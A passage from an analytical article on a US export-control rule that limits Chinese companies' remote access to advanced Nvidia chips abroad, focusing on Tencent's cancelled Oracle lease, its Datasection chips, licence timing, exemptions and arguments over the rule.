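BIS writes that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat is less direct than a fine, perhaps because an operator that only keeps its servers running is not shipping anything, but it would still be serious for any company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips. Oracle is spending tens of billions of dollars on new data centres and could not risk its chip supply for a customer worth $1.4 billion a year. Datasection has fewer other customers to rely on, but it would also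 need new chips to grow.

An operator must obtain a licence by mid-February, and applying by then is not enough. BIS often takes months over difficult applications, so an operator that started in late November could easily still be waiting when the period ended.

The 90 days probably would not help with the Oracle lease. If Oracle had stopped serving Tencent before 19 November, or had not started by then, a revived lease would be a new service, and Oracle would need a licence before switching the chips on for Tencent.

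### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

Tencent could use the exemption for recommending videos and probably for some advertising, but it has good reasons to run most of that work in China. ByteDance and Alibaba stand to gain more, because ByteDance owns TikTok and Alibaba has several online shops outside China.

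The exemption is also harder to enforce than the threshold. An operator can count chips and check where a customer has its headquarters, but it usually can't see what the customer's programs are doing. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. Some newer recommendation systems use large language models, so even an honest customer may not know whether the exemption applies.

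### Why the exemption for American companies does not help Oracle

Separately from its licence requirement for Chinese customers, the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan says these reports are monthly.

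Oracle is an American company, so its suppliers can use this exemption when they send chips to its Malaysian data centres. But the exemption only removes the licence requirement based on destination. A supplier that knows more than 12 million TPP will go to Tencent still needs a licence because of the customer.

| Example | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of Chinese customers? |
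|---|---|---|
| Oracle in Malaysia, 100,000 H100s for an American company | No, with reports | No |
| Oracle in Malaysia, 100,000 H100s for Tencent | No, with reports | Yes |
| Oracle in Malaysia, 500 H100s for Tencent and no other Chinese customers | No, with reports | No |
| Datasection in Japan, 5,000 B200s for Tencent | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia, 5,000 B200s for a local bank | Yes | No |

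The exemption gives Oracle an advantage over local competitors in South-East Asia, which now need licences for their own chips. Oracle may therefore find other customers for the capacity that Tencent would have used.

### The dispute about earlier leases

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Wiley's account of the law gives reason to doubt them, since BIS had twice advised that it did not regulate computing over a network.

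An operator that relied on that advice has a good defence, at least if it served an ordinary commercial customer. The defence would be weaker if the operator had known of a military purpose. It might also be weaker if the Chinese customer had so much control over the servers that BIS could treat them as shipped to that customer, since such shipments have required a licence since 2023.

This matters even for operators that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, because an operator applying for a licence for an existing service has to tell BIS what it has been doing. An operator that fears BIS will call the past service illegal may prefer to end the lease quietly. Tencent could then lose foreign computing power well before February, even where BIS might have granted a licence.

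### Tencent's warning of a delay

On the 18 November results call, Lau said that restrictions now limited both the computing power Tencent leased and the computing power it owned, and that the next Hy model might take longer as a result. The Oracle cancellation and the new rule explain the limits on leased computing power. When Lau mentioned owned computing power, he may have meant the H200s that Nvidia had stopped shipping to China. Tencent may also have been unsure how the rule would affect the older Nvidia chips in its own data centres abroad.

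Lau's statement is better evidence than most of what executives say about chips, because admitting a delay was worse for Tencent's reputation and share price than repeating Lau's 2025 assurance to investors that the company had enough chips. The admission also gave Tencent an excuse if its next model was late for other reasons, but the company could have waited to use that excuse until the model was late.

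Lau did not say how long the delay would be. It probably depends a good deal on how long Tencent can use Datasection's chips. If Tencent had all 10,000 B300s in Sydney and ran them at 40% of their peak speed, the final pre-training run of the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter successor would take about 54 days. On the 10,000 H200s in China, it would take more than four months. To finish in Sydney before the 90 days ran out, Tencent would have to start by about Christmas. It would probably have to skip some of the larger experiments, as it did with Hy4, and a failed run would leave no time for another. There is no public evidence that Tencent is attempting this.

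Mitchell's point that Chinese chips can handle much of Tencent's inference is compatible with Lau's warning. Tencent could move WorkBuddy and the models it hosts onto Chinese chips and free some of its Nvidia chips for training, but many of those would probably be H20s, which are slow at training.

### Whether the lease could return

On paper, Tencent seems more likely to win approval to lease the chips than it would have been to buy them. BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case, but presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to install its own advanced chips in a third country. BIS could, for example, approve a smaller lease, or one that barred Tencent from training large models.

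In practice, a licence for 100,000 chips seems unlikely soon. Less than two weeks before BIS released the rule, officials in the same administration had pressed Oracle to drop the lease. BIS writes that it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, and training was probably a large part of why Tencent wanted them. Oracle would also have to be willing to revive the lease after its public cancellation, at a price below October's market rate.

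Neither Oracle nor Tencent has announced a licence application, but one could exist without being public, because US law generally keeps such applications confidential. The records of Tencent's H200 licences became public only when a congressional committee released them.

A lawsuit would be a poor alternative because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Public comments might do more, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. But if the chips were H100s, the Oracle lease would exceed even a tenfold higher threshold 13 times over.

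### Arguments about the rule

The main argument for the rule is that a chip does the same work wherever it is. If the United States has good reason to keep Tencent from buying 100,000 advanced chips, letting it rent them in Malaysia defeats much of the purpose. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use such computing power to build models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Tencent's models are commercial, but anyone, including the Chinese military, can download the weights of Hy4.

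The rule also affects access to foreign chips, which China cannot quickly replace. Lau's warning suggests that losing them slows training, as BIS intends.

Critics can reply that renting is the safer way to do business with Chinese companies, because Oracle keeps the chips, earns the money and can cut the customer off. The cancellation ended Tencent's access to 100,000 chips without anyone having to recover them. But cutting off a customer does not undo the training it has already completed, and by then the customer has copied the model's weights home.

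The rule is harder to defend alongside the H200 licences. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent to install in China, where the United States could never get them back, and then restricted access to similar chips in American-owned buildings. Possible reasons for the difference are that Blackwell chips are faster than the H200, that the government takes a share of H200 sales, and that a licence gives BIS control over the numbers in both cases. But if the Oracle chips were H100s, the government was stricter about the arrangement that left it with more control.

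The rule also treats all uses of the chips alike, except for recommendation systems, so Tencent's suppliers could need a licence for chips that only run WorkBuddy for offices in Jakarta. If a tenth of WorkBuddy's tokens came from abroad, serving them with Hy4 flash would take about 4,400 H100s by the earlier estimate, nearly six times the threshold. A higher threshold for inference would reduce this problem, but operators would then have to work out what their customers were using the chips for.

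Another objection is that the rule will help Huawei by sending it Tencent's business, as the officials from Guangdong wanted. This argument is weaker in the short run, because Huawei already has plenty of customers. It becomes stronger towards 2030, if Chinese factories can make enough memory by then. Developers who have spent several years adapting their software to Huawei's chips would have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington relaxed the rule.
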